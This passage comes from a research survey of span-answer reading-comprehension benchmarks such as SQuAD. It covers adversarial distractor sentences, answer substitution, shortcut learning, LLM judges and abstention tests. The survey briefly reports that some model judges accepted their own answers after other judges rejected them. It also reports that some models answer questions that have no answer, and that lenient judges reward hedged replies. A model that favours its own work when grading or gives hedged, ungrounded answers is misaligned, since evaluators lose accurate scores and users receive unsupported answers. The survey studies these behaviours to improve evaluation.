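3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the two into a statement, "Jeff Dean designed the Eton Bridge."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or would change the right answer.

The new sentence goes at the end of the passage. The right answer is still Anna Teller, who designed the Harrow Bridge. But the new sentence shares "designed" and "Bridge" with the question, while the sentence about Teller shares only "designed", so a system that follows the type-matching rule will change its answer to Jeff Dean.

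Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions after adding a sentence to each passage. One version added a random approved sentence. The other tried every approved sentence, up to five per question, and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. The table gives F1 scores, and the average in the middle column is calculated from the models' separate scores.

| Who answered | Original passage | Random distracting sentence | Most damaging sentence |
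|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column overstates the harm because it keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and anyone scored that way will sometimes lose marks by chance. With a sentence picked at random, the models lost about 29 points and people lost 3.4. The added sentences were generally sound, since a hand check of 100 cases where a model had failed found only one sentence that could be read as a genuine answer.

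When the four models studied most closely made new errors, they chose a span from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Of the questions that one of these models, a version of BiDAF, still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it began to get wrong, so its successes were not always a sign of better reading. All 16 models predate large language models, so the size of their fall in accuracy can't be assumed to apply to current systems.

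Training on distracting sentences helped BiDAF much less when the test sentences differed in position and fake answers from those in training. Jia and Liang retrained the model on SQuAD together with copies of the questions whose passages contained an automatically generated distracting sentence, uncorrected by crowdworkers. On passages with the most damaging sentences, its F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean. The retrained model scored 39.2, little better than the 34.3 of a model trained without such sentences. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a short list of names.

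*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) traces the failure to the same two cues and recommends training on more varied distracting sentences. When the distracting sentence swapped a word for its opposite, the model also needed an extra input that marked how words were related in meaning. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tests another method, which slightly alters the numbers representing words during training. This raised ordinary scores, and the better results on Jia and Liang's passages came mostly from that general improvement. Jia and Liang later worked with Rajpurkar on the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0.

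### Changing the fact that answers the question

Unlike adding a distracting sentence, changing the relevant fact in a passage changes the right answer. It therefore tests whether a model takes its answer from the text or from memory.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this for answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. A program replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. One passage then reads that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the correct answer to a question about whom it fought changes from Germany to Taiwan. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted the new replies into the original answer, the substitute, and anything else.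 Their main measure is

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or 29%, because the 30 other replies don't count.

The researchers trained T5, a model that writes its own answers, on Natural Questions. It rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in that set, but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. So most of what the model repeated from memory came from its question-answering training. Larger versions of T5 repeated more, with the ratio on familiar answers rising from under 15% for the smallest (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

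Systems that copy a span from the passage had a ratio close to zero because the original answer no longer occurs in the text. But on questions they had answered correctly before the substitution, they gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA. In a sample of 40 such answers, 65% were unrelated spans from the passage. Another 25% nearly matched the substitute, like "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", so part of the apparent failure comes from the scoring.

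Training on altered passages worked better here than training on distracting sentences had. Longpre and colleagues enlarged T5's training data by a quarter with altered copies of passages, and the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Exact match on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0, and on NewsQA, which the model hadn't trained on, from 21.4 to 25.8. Training only on passages that contain the answer also kept the ratio low, because the model learned that it could rely on the passage. Models can still repeat the original answer when no passage supports it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models many passages per question and found that 2% to 15% repetition remained after the answer had changed in all of them.

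A low ratio isn't always a sign of careful reading. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may never have learned the original answer, and so couldn't repeat it. Longpre's selection of questions doesn't rule this out, because the model had the original passage when it answered them.

### Replacing every name and number

Replacing only the answer makes the passage contradict what the model learned about everything else in it. *MemoReason*, a benchmark that Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues released in September 2026, instead replaces all the names, numbers and dates, so that the altered passage describes a world the model did not encounter in training.

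Tighidet and colleagues started from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten invented versions of each of the 1,200 questions, using hand-written rules to keep each version coherent. If the Harrow Bridge passage were among the 100, the rules would require the wooden bridge to be built before the flood and the new bridge to open after it. They also searched the web to check that the invented names didn't belong to anything real. Because every invented question has the same structure as its real counterpart, a difference in scores between the two sets can't come from one having harder questions. They say that such a difference in difficulty could explain the gap reported in an earlier benchmark, CofCa.

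Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, answers and rules, and 15 people then checked them in about 200 hours, or two hours per article. They corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs, which is a good reason to check even a strong model's drafts before using them. The figure isn't a general error rate for generated questions, because a correction could be minor and these questions had to work with ten rewrites of their passage.

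A quarter of the question types are extractive, meaning the text states the answer. The others need arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or some other inference. The table shows how many percentage points lower nine models scored on invented passages than on real ones, for questions whose answer changes with the passage. The last column covers the reasoning questions each model got wrong on invented passages and gives the share where it wrote the real-world answer.

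| Model | Loss on extractive questions | Loss on reasoning questions | Reasoning errors that gave the real-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 9.3 | 8.1 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.8 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 6.0 | 7.8 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 5.4 | 6.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.2 | 6.5 | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.0% |
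| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 6.6 | 3.2% |

Only the extractive column bears on span questions. All nine models lost accuracy there, but the losses for OLMo-3 7B Instruct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 are within the margin of error. The losses on reasoning questions are more uniform, and all are statistically significant. The largest drop was 15.7 points, by the small model OLMo-3 7B Instruct on questions that need an inference other than arithmetic or dates. Over all the questions, including some whose answer stays the same and some that the passage doesn't answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores. Its accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 92.3%, but it made 1.8 times as many errors.

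The models rarely gave the real-world answer, which made up at most 1.0% of the errors on extractive questions. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar material helps models by some means other than recall of a stored answer.

The design can't fully support that conclusion, though. When every name in the question is invented, nothing in it points to the stored fact, so a model that recites answers about the Apollo programme wouldn't be expected to recite them for an invented programme. It could have scored well on the real version by reciting, then made ordinary reading mistakes on the invented one. The low rate does show that models weren't recognising the real version behind the invented names. A separate experiment replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half and partly recovered beyond it, which suggests that a mixture of real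 and invented facts is harder to read than a wholly invented text.

OLMo-3 7B Think, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a score that fell more than the Instruct version's from real reasoning questions to invented ones. It beat Instruct by 15.0 points on the real questions and by 12.6 on the invented ones.

### Whether a lower score means the model wasn't reading

Suppose someone changes the opening date of the Harrow Bridge in the passage to 1874, and a model that used to answer "1871" now gets the question wrong. If it still answers "1871", it has ignored the passage. If it answers "1790", it has taken the wrong date from the passage. Both errors lower the score equally, so researchers have to report which wrong answer the model gave. By this standard, Jia and Liang's models were using the passage, since nearly all their new errors came from the added sentence, but they did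 not detect that the sentence was about something else.

Altering a passage may also spoil the question. When Longpre and colleagues asked people to highlight the answer in passages with a substituted name, they chose the expected span 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original passages. A model's accuracy could drop by several points for the same reason, so Jia and Liang's test of people is very important to their result.

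A model may also have reason to doubt an altered passage. Another of Longpre's experiments replaced the answer with something of a different type, so that the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. When a name replaced a number or a date, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. In a reading test, the answer should come from the passage, but an assistant that accepted every false statement in a document would be easy to mislead.

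Whether a model answers from memory or from the text it is given depends on details that have little to do with reading. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, but rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in a model from the Pythia family, but lowered it by 28 to 39 points in some models from other families. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim, which is closer to a reading test, made all 31 models more likely to follow the text.

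The opposite result doesn't prove that the model read the passage either. If an experimenter changes the opening date to 1874 and the model answers "1874", the answer came from the passage, but the type-matching rule would also give it, because 1874 is now the only date beside "Harrow Bridge". Adding a distracting sentence would show whether the model relies on that rule, but not whether it memorised the answer and ignored the text. An experimenter has to make both changes to test for both shortcuts.

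### Training questions that reward shortcuts

Models could learn these habits from the questions they train on. To test this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made pairs of nearly identical training items from SQuAD. Only one item in each pair could be solved by a shortcut.

One set uses "who", "when" and "where" questions that were reworded by translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The hard item pairs the reworded question with the full passage, which contains several dates or names that could be mistaken for the answer. The easy item leaves out the sentences that contain the wrong candidates. For a question about when the Harrow Bridge opened, the easy version would omit the sentence with 1790 and 1868, so a reader could answer correctly by picking any date left in the passage.

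The researchers then trained models on mixtures of easy and hard items and tested them on hard ones. BiDAF's F1 was 69 when every training item was hard and 55 when 90% were easy. BERT also got worse on hard items as the easy share rose. Scores on easy items hardly changed with the mixture, so hard questions taught the models to answer both kinds. BERT learned easy items faster, reaching an F1 of 90 on its easy training items after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. In a hand check, six of 36 answerable hard items did not require understanding the rewording, which would make the measured effect smaller.

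A model can also learn to use the position of the answer as a shortcut. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 on the ordinary development questions was 37.5, compared with 85.1 after training on a random sample of the same size. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else. Shuffling the sentences in the training passages raised its overall score to 81.9.

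Ko and colleagues also found a remedy that leaves the passages intact. During training, they combine the model's probability pᵢ for each position i with a number bᵢ that reflects how often training answers occur there:

combined probability of position i ∝ pᵢ × bᵢᵍ

The second factor already accounts for the habit of looking at the first sentence, so training doesn't reward the model for learning it, and the model has to learn something else. The model also learns the exponent g, which sets how much the second factor counts. At test time, the researchers use only pᵢ. This method raised BERT's F1 from 37.5 to 81.6.

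With the full SQuAD training set, the remedy made almost no difference (88.6 without it and 88.4 with it). About a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence, which evidently isn't enough to do much harm. But the development questions are skewed the same way, so they would not readily reveal a mild bias. A generator that draws most of its answers from the opening of each passage could produce a much more lopsided set, and test questions from the same generator would not reveal the fault.

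Some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions for which three shortcuts all worked. The answer was in the first sentence, that sentence best matched the question's words, and the answer was the only name or date of its type. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked, or none did. The models scored highest when only the position shortcut worked, and this lead appeared within the first few hundred training steps. They also scored higher when only word matching or only type matching worked than when no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture.

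Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails. They found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer of these counterexamples are needed to stop a model from depending on it. Adding a small number of questions answered later in the passage can therefore correct a bias towards the first sentence. Word matching and type matching need more counterexamples, and adding them was not always enough.

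### Writing questions until a model fails

One way to get training questions that shortcuts can't solve is to have people write them against a model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) followed SQuAD's procedure, but after a worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, a model answered it too. If the F1 between the two answers was above 40%, the worker tried again, so the dataset kept only questions the model failed. The researchers did this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa in turn, and collected 12,000 questions against each.

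The workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Their questions reused less of the passage's wording than SQuAD's do. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 2.0 words in the set written against RoBERTa and 3.0 in SQuAD. Fewer of the answers were dates and names, which type matching finds easily, and more of the questions required a comparison or background knowledge.

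Questions written against a model were also less reliable. The researchers counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave the same answer as its writer. Of the questions written against BiDAF, 88.0% were answerable, compared with 82.6% of those written against RoBERTa. Because this method keeps only questions that the model gets wrong, it tends to collect questions with wrong gold answers. The researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the development and test sets but did not check the training questions this way.

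Some questions are hard for only one particular copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random initialization, it correctly answered 19.7% of the development questions that had been selected because the first copy got them wrong. They suggest using several models at once as the opponent.

The next table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on four tests after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The last two tests contain only questions with a single span as the answer.

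| Training questions | SQuAD | Written to beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on questions written against the weakest model gave most of the benefit on the hard tests and lowered SQuAD scores only a little. Training on questions written against stronger models lowered them more, perhaps because those questions are less like ordinary ones. SQuAD scores did not drop when the researchers added the adversarial questions to all of SQuAD instead of training on them alone. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD, up from 86.3 without the added questions, and 45.9 on the questions written to beat it, up from 26.7.

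SQuAD's questions came from different workers under different conditions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the model opponent. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment that could isolate it. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and earned the same basic pay, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

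Training on the adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. On the questions that Bartolo's workers had written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model reached an exact match of 21.9 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 12.8 after training on ordinary ones. On the 12 datasets of the MRQA competition, most of which were not collected adversarially, models trained on the ordinary questions usually did better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six. DROP, which was also collected using a model as an adversary, was often an exception. Adding the original training questions narrowed the gap but did not give the adversarial questions a clear advantage.

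Training on a random sample of the adversarial group's questions usually produced a better model than training only on those that had fooled the model they were written against. Kaushik and colleagues think the bonus changed what people asked. In their samples, 7 of 100 ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of 100 chosen at random from those written against BERT. A few workers broke the instructions and asked about the text itself rather than its content, for example which number in the passage is one less than its largest number. The researchers suggest giving workers an existing question to edit until the model fails, which would keep the new questions closer to the ones people normally ask.

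## How span-answer datasets are used to test language models

Researchers who train systems on generated or altered questions usually test them on SQuAD or a similar dataset. Developers of general language models use the same datasets to compare models and to track progress during training. These models write free text instead of pointing at a span, so the old scoring rules work poorly for them.

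### From pointing at a span to writing an answer

Early systems, including BiDAF and the question-answering versions of BERT and RoBERTa, returned the words between the most likely start and end of the answer, so every answer was a span. Stanford kept the test questions secret and ranked the systems on a public leaderboard. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) report in *SAGE-QA* that people have an exact-match score of 86.8 on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard and the best system has 90.9.

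A general language model doesn't have to copy its answer from the passage. According to the same paper, ChatGPT in 2023 reached an exact match of only 44.4 on the first SQuAD and 18.1 on SQuAD 2.0. Sekharan and colleagues tested newer models on 10,000 of SQuAD 2.0's development questions, about half of them unanswerable. They also fine-tuned (trained further) three open models on 87,000 of the dataset's training questions.

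| Model | Exact match | Unanswerable questions it answered | Exact match after fine-tuning | Unanswerable questions it answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 51.1% | 90.9 | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 39.8% | 87.5 | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 28.9% | 94.2 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 8.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 11.3% | – | – |

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored higher than two far stronger models from 2026. Fine-tuning probably raised its exact-match score by teaching it where SQuAD's workers tend to begin and end an answer. The small model is unlikely to understand the passages better than the stronger models do.

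### One test item, from prompt to score

One SQuAD 2.0 passage discusses the travelling salesman problem, a puzzle about planning a route through many places. It explains that solving the puzzle for Germany's 15 largest cities is of little use for other cases, such as a short tour of Milan. The question asks for an example of a case that the German solution doesn't settle. The shortest of the three gold answers is "round trip through all sites in Milan". The other two add that the trip is at most 10 km long, and one of those also begins with "asking for". A test would run as follows:

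1. The prompt gives the model the passage and the question. It tells the model to answer from the passage alone, and to return a pair of empty brackets if the passage has no answer. A fixed output format keeps the model from adding explanations.
2. The model replies "a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan".
3. The scoring program turns the reply into lower case and deletes "a", which leaves 12 words.
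4. The program compares these words with each gold answer and keeps the best result. Exact match is 0. Eight of the 12 words occur in one of the longer gold answers, which has 15 words, so precision is 0.67, recall is 0.53 and F1 is 0.59.

The reply is correct, but exact match gives it the same score as "Berlin".

Normalisation can also make an answer look like a refusal. If the correct answer to a question about vitamins is "A", normalisation deletes it as an article and leaves an empty string, which is also the gold answer to an unanswerable question. Sekharan and colleagues avoid this by recording whether the model declined before they normalise its reply. Their "F1" counts whole questions instead of shared words, so readers can't compare it with the F1 scores in other papers.

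Models that have not learned to follow instructions continue whatever text they receive, so testers put a few solved examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern.

### Which sets recent test suites include

Developers still commonly use span-answer datasets to test a model while building it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a suite of 43 tasks for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The suite includes SQuAD, DROP, Natural Questions and CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation about a passage. Each of these has two versions, one in which the model writes the answer and one in which it chooses from a list. The table gives the scores of five of the larger models.

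| Base model | SQuAD, written | SQuAD, chosen | CoQA, written | CoQA, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9 | 97.7 | 73.9 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.4 | 97.7 | 12.4 | 95.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 90.7 | 95.7 | 72.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.9 | 97.9 | 40.4 | 96.8 |

Qwen 2.5 32B scored 33 points lower when writing the SQuAD answers than when choosing them. The 7B version scored 87.0 on the written test, so the larger one probably understood the passages but wrote its answers in a form that the scoring rejects. Gemma 3's score of 12.4 on CoQA probably has a similar cause. Apart from Qwen, the 12 larger models in the report scored between 89.1 and 94.5 on written SQuAD answers.

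SQuAD distinguishes small models much more clearly. *Byte Language Models* (2026) tests models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters without having them generate text. For each candidate answer, a program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its words, then takes the candidate with the highest total as the model's choice. Among ordinary models, which process text in word pieces, SQuAD scores rose from 66.8 for the smallest to 85.8 for the largest. Models that process text byte by byte scored about four to five points higher at every size.

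Other test suites use different datasets. *FlexOlmo* (2025) uses CoQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and DROP as its five tests of written answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only DROP to test reading comprehension, gives the model no solved examples and scores the answers by F1.

A "SQuAD score" can come from exact match, F1, a choice from a list or a comparison of probabilities. The testing tool DeepEval instead has an LLM judge decide whether the reply agrees with the gold answer. In an example from its documentation, "two atoms" can pass when the gold answer is "2". Scores from different methods can't be compared, even on the same questions.

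### Why exact match underrates written answers

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how far the old scores differ from people's judgements. They took about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: DROP, HotpotQA, Quoref (whose questions require working out whom or what a phrase refers to) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (whose questions combine several facts). Eight open models reasoned step by step before answering. Three other models acted as judges, each marking answers correct or incorrect after seeing the question, passage, gold answer and six solved examples.

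The table gives the DROP scores of five of the models. The judge is Qwen 2.5 72B, which agreed best with people. It graded only the answers that failed exact match, and the rest counted as correct.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 49.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 78.3 |
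| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 8.8 | 60.6 |

The small Gemma model scores higher than Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B on exact match, but lower than both when the judge scores the answers. Many of the failures come from the form of the answer. One model answered "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" when the gold answer was "2". Base models scored much higher on written DROP answers in the Olmo 3 tests, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.3, so a score near zero can reflect the prompt and the scoring more than how well the model reads.

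To check the judges, two of the researchers marked answers by hand. They sampled 200 questions, removed 39 because the gold answer was wrong, and marked eight answers to each of the remaining 161, or 1,288 in total. The correlation with their verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 (counting a score of at least 0.5 as correct), 0.65 for the weakest judge and 0.85 for the best. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised F1's correlation only to 0.45.

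The sample was probably not typical. Llama 3.1 70B had an exact match of 61.0 on Quoref and 34.2 on DROP, yet none of its answers in the hand-marked sample matched exactly. That would be almost impossible in a random sample, so the sample seems to have come largely from questions on which exact match had failed. Exact match can rarely agree with people on such questions, so 0.22 is probably too low an estimate of their agreement on ordinary ones. Wrong gold answers also make exact match fail, so their true share is probably below 39 in 200.

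The best judge agreed closely with people on numbers (0.90) and names (0.86) but poorly on jobs (0.35), though the last figure rests on only nine questions. One of these asked which profession two men shared. The gold answer was "actor", and a model listed five professions, including actor. The human marker rejected the list, but the judge accepted it.

The judges agreed with people slightly more often without the passage, and Qwen's correlation rose to 0.91. However, the researchers had already checked that the gold answers to these questions were sound, and a judge without the passage cannot detect a wrong gold answer. The researchers also tested whether judges favour their own answers by counting how often a model accepted its own answer when six other judges all rejected it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in under 1% for the other three models tested, Llama 3.1 70B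 and two versions of Qwen 2.

Judges also make errors. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares three judges and finds that pairs of them agree on whether an answer is correct 89.4% of the time. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a small BERT model as a judge of answers to CoQA, DROP, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0. Its accuracy was mostly between 83% and 94%, depending on the dataset and on the model that wrote the answers. Such a judge works well enough when exact match is 50 points off, but it can't rank two models that differ by a point or two.

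### What a lenient judge no longer tests

Sekharan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to mark the same replies by two standards. For the first, they gave it only the gold answers and asked whether each reply meant the same as one of them. For the second, they gave it the passage and the question without any gold answer, and asked whether the passage fully supported the reply.

On answerable questions, 888 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers failed exact match. The judge accepted 35.5% of these as equivalent to a gold answer and 95.3% as supported by the passage. Most of the difference comes from replies that include a detail the gold answer lacks or leave out one it has. The choice of standard also changes which model leads. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on exact match, 86.7 to 85.2, Claude led on equivalence, 92.8 to 91.7, and both scored 98.0 on support from the passage.

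A judge that accepts paraphrases and extra detail no longer tests whether a model can copy a span and stop where the answer ends. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but it matters a great deal for software that highlights a clause in a contract or quotes a witness, because a paraphrase is useless there. A lenient judge also rewards hedging, as the list of five professions shows.

Another weakness of a judge that sees only the gold answer is that it will accept a correct reply the model recalled from training. One way to keep the original test is to report both the judge's score and the share of replies that occur word for word in the passage. Computing that share takes only a text search.

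### Asking the questions without their passages

In closed-book testing, researchers remove the passages and use the questions to test a model's knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026) did this with SQuAD in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* to test whether models can predict which questions they can answer. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each of 1,000 questions without the paragraph, then checked whether they could.

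On SQuAD, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Apart from some models being better overall, knowing that one model was confident and another was not was almost no help in predicting which would do better. The other models' answers were as useful as a model's own. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, its own yes or no favoured the one it got right 73% of the time, counting ties as half, and the consensus of the models did so 75% of the time.

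Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. Some SQuAD questions are probably clear only with their paragraph, and any model can tell from the wording that it can't answer "When did the bridge open?" without one. If the gold answer is "1871", a model that correctly gives the opening date of a different bridge will be marked wrong, and its score will understate what it knows.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to estimate how common underspecified questions are in four other sets. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions as underspecified, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a set whose questions combine several facts. Its labels were right for 77% of 150 questions that an expert had checked, so these shares are rough. The question in the paper's title comes from Natural Questions.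 Its gold answer is Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The right answer depends on the championship, the year and the meaning of "richest".

The researchers then had a model rewrite the underspecified questions to fit their gold answers. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 37.0 to 57.3 on those from Natural Questions and from 34.6 to 51.8 on those from HotpotQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell slightly on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions already stand alone. The rewriting model had the gold answers and may have added hints, so the researchers describe the gains as an upper limit.

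They did not test SQuAD, whose questions are probably affected more than search queries are. Anyone who wants a closed-book test can drop the questions that don't stand alone. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) does this with Natural Questions, keeping only those that AmbigQA's workers had marked as unambiguous.

### Hiding the passage in a long text

Testers also use SQuAD to check whether a model can find a paragraph in a very long input. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) includes SQuAD and HotpotQA tasks with inputs of 128,000 words. It tested ten models from five organisations, all of which accept inputs of at least 300,000 words or word pieces. The tasks come from *RULER* (2024), which reports that nearly all of its 17 models found a single planted sentence almost perfectly but did much worse on harder tasks as the text grew longer.

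*RULER* relies on artificial inputs partly because models can't answer questions about them from memory. Its SQuAD task lacks that advantage because the questions are about real people and events. A model that answers correctly may have found the paragraph among the 128,000 words or already known the answer. Running the same questions without the text, as in the no-document tests described earlier, would show how much the long input helped.

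A longer input can also make a sound question ambiguous. "Who designed the bridge?" has one answer when the input is only its own paragraph, but may have several if the input also includes paragraphs about other bridges. HELM uses only 100 questions per task. If a model's true score is 80%, chance alone could move its result by up to eight points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

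### Declining to answer

SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions test whether a model declines when the passage has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) included them among 20 datasets in which a model should decline some questions. A Llama 3.1 8B judge labeled whether each reply declined to answer, and its labels matched the researchers' 88% of the time. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, averaged over the datasets.

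Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 declined to answer 66% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Training a model to reason in writing before it answers made the results worse. Qwen 2.5 32B declined 71% of the time, but s1.1, a reasoning model built from it, declined only 43%. Llama 3.3 70B declined 66% of the time, and the reasoning model built from it 46%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages are averages over very different tasks, such as questions with false premises and unsolved scientific problems.

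On SQuAD 2.0 alone, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 8.5% and 11.3% of the questions labeled unanswerable. These figures may exaggerate their failures. Sekharan and colleagues' judge compared the answers with the passages and accepted 385 of Claude's 426 and 517 of Gemini's 564 as fully supported, which is 7.7% and 10.3% of all the questions labeled unanswerable. Rajpurkar's team checked 100 such questions by hand and found that the passage answered seven, which, given the small sample, suggests a true share of roughly 3% to 14%.

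So the judge may be mostly right, in which case the two models wrongly answered only about 1% of the questions that have no answer. But nobody has checked its verdicts by hand, and it could accept the same plausible wrong answers as the models. The true failure rate lies between about 1% and the 8.5% or 11.3% that the labels imply.

Models still often answer when the format suggests that an answer exists. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports tests in which the correct option was removed from some multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but it still chose an option for 21% of the RACE questions that had no correct one. The Qwen models did so for 90% to 100% of such questions on every benchmark. SQuAD 2.0 prompts that mention the option of declining make the task easier because they tell the model what to look for.

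*A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) finds that some SQuAD 2.0 questions are unlikely to occur to anyone who doesn't already know the passage. In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) collected more natural questions from peer reviews of scientific papers. The papers' own authors looked for answers in the published versions and reported that these did not contain enough information to answer 112 of the 579 questions. Declining SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions is easier than recognizing that a long scientific paper omits a detail.

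Testers also need to include answerable questions, or a model could score perfectly by always declining to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench to test a new training method, with 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable.

### Leaked questions and scores near the ceiling

The questions and answers in SQuAD's development set are public, so they may be in a language model's training text. Sekharan and colleagues kept their fine-tuning questions separate from their test questions, but the models may still have been trained on the test questions before fine-tuning. The passages come from Wikipedia and are almost certainly in the training text. Olmo 3's training text, for example, includes about 2.5 billion words and word pieces from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

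Training on similar questions can also raise scores, even if no test questions leak into the training data. Olmo 3's developers added question-and-answer data only after the first and longest stage of training, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results.

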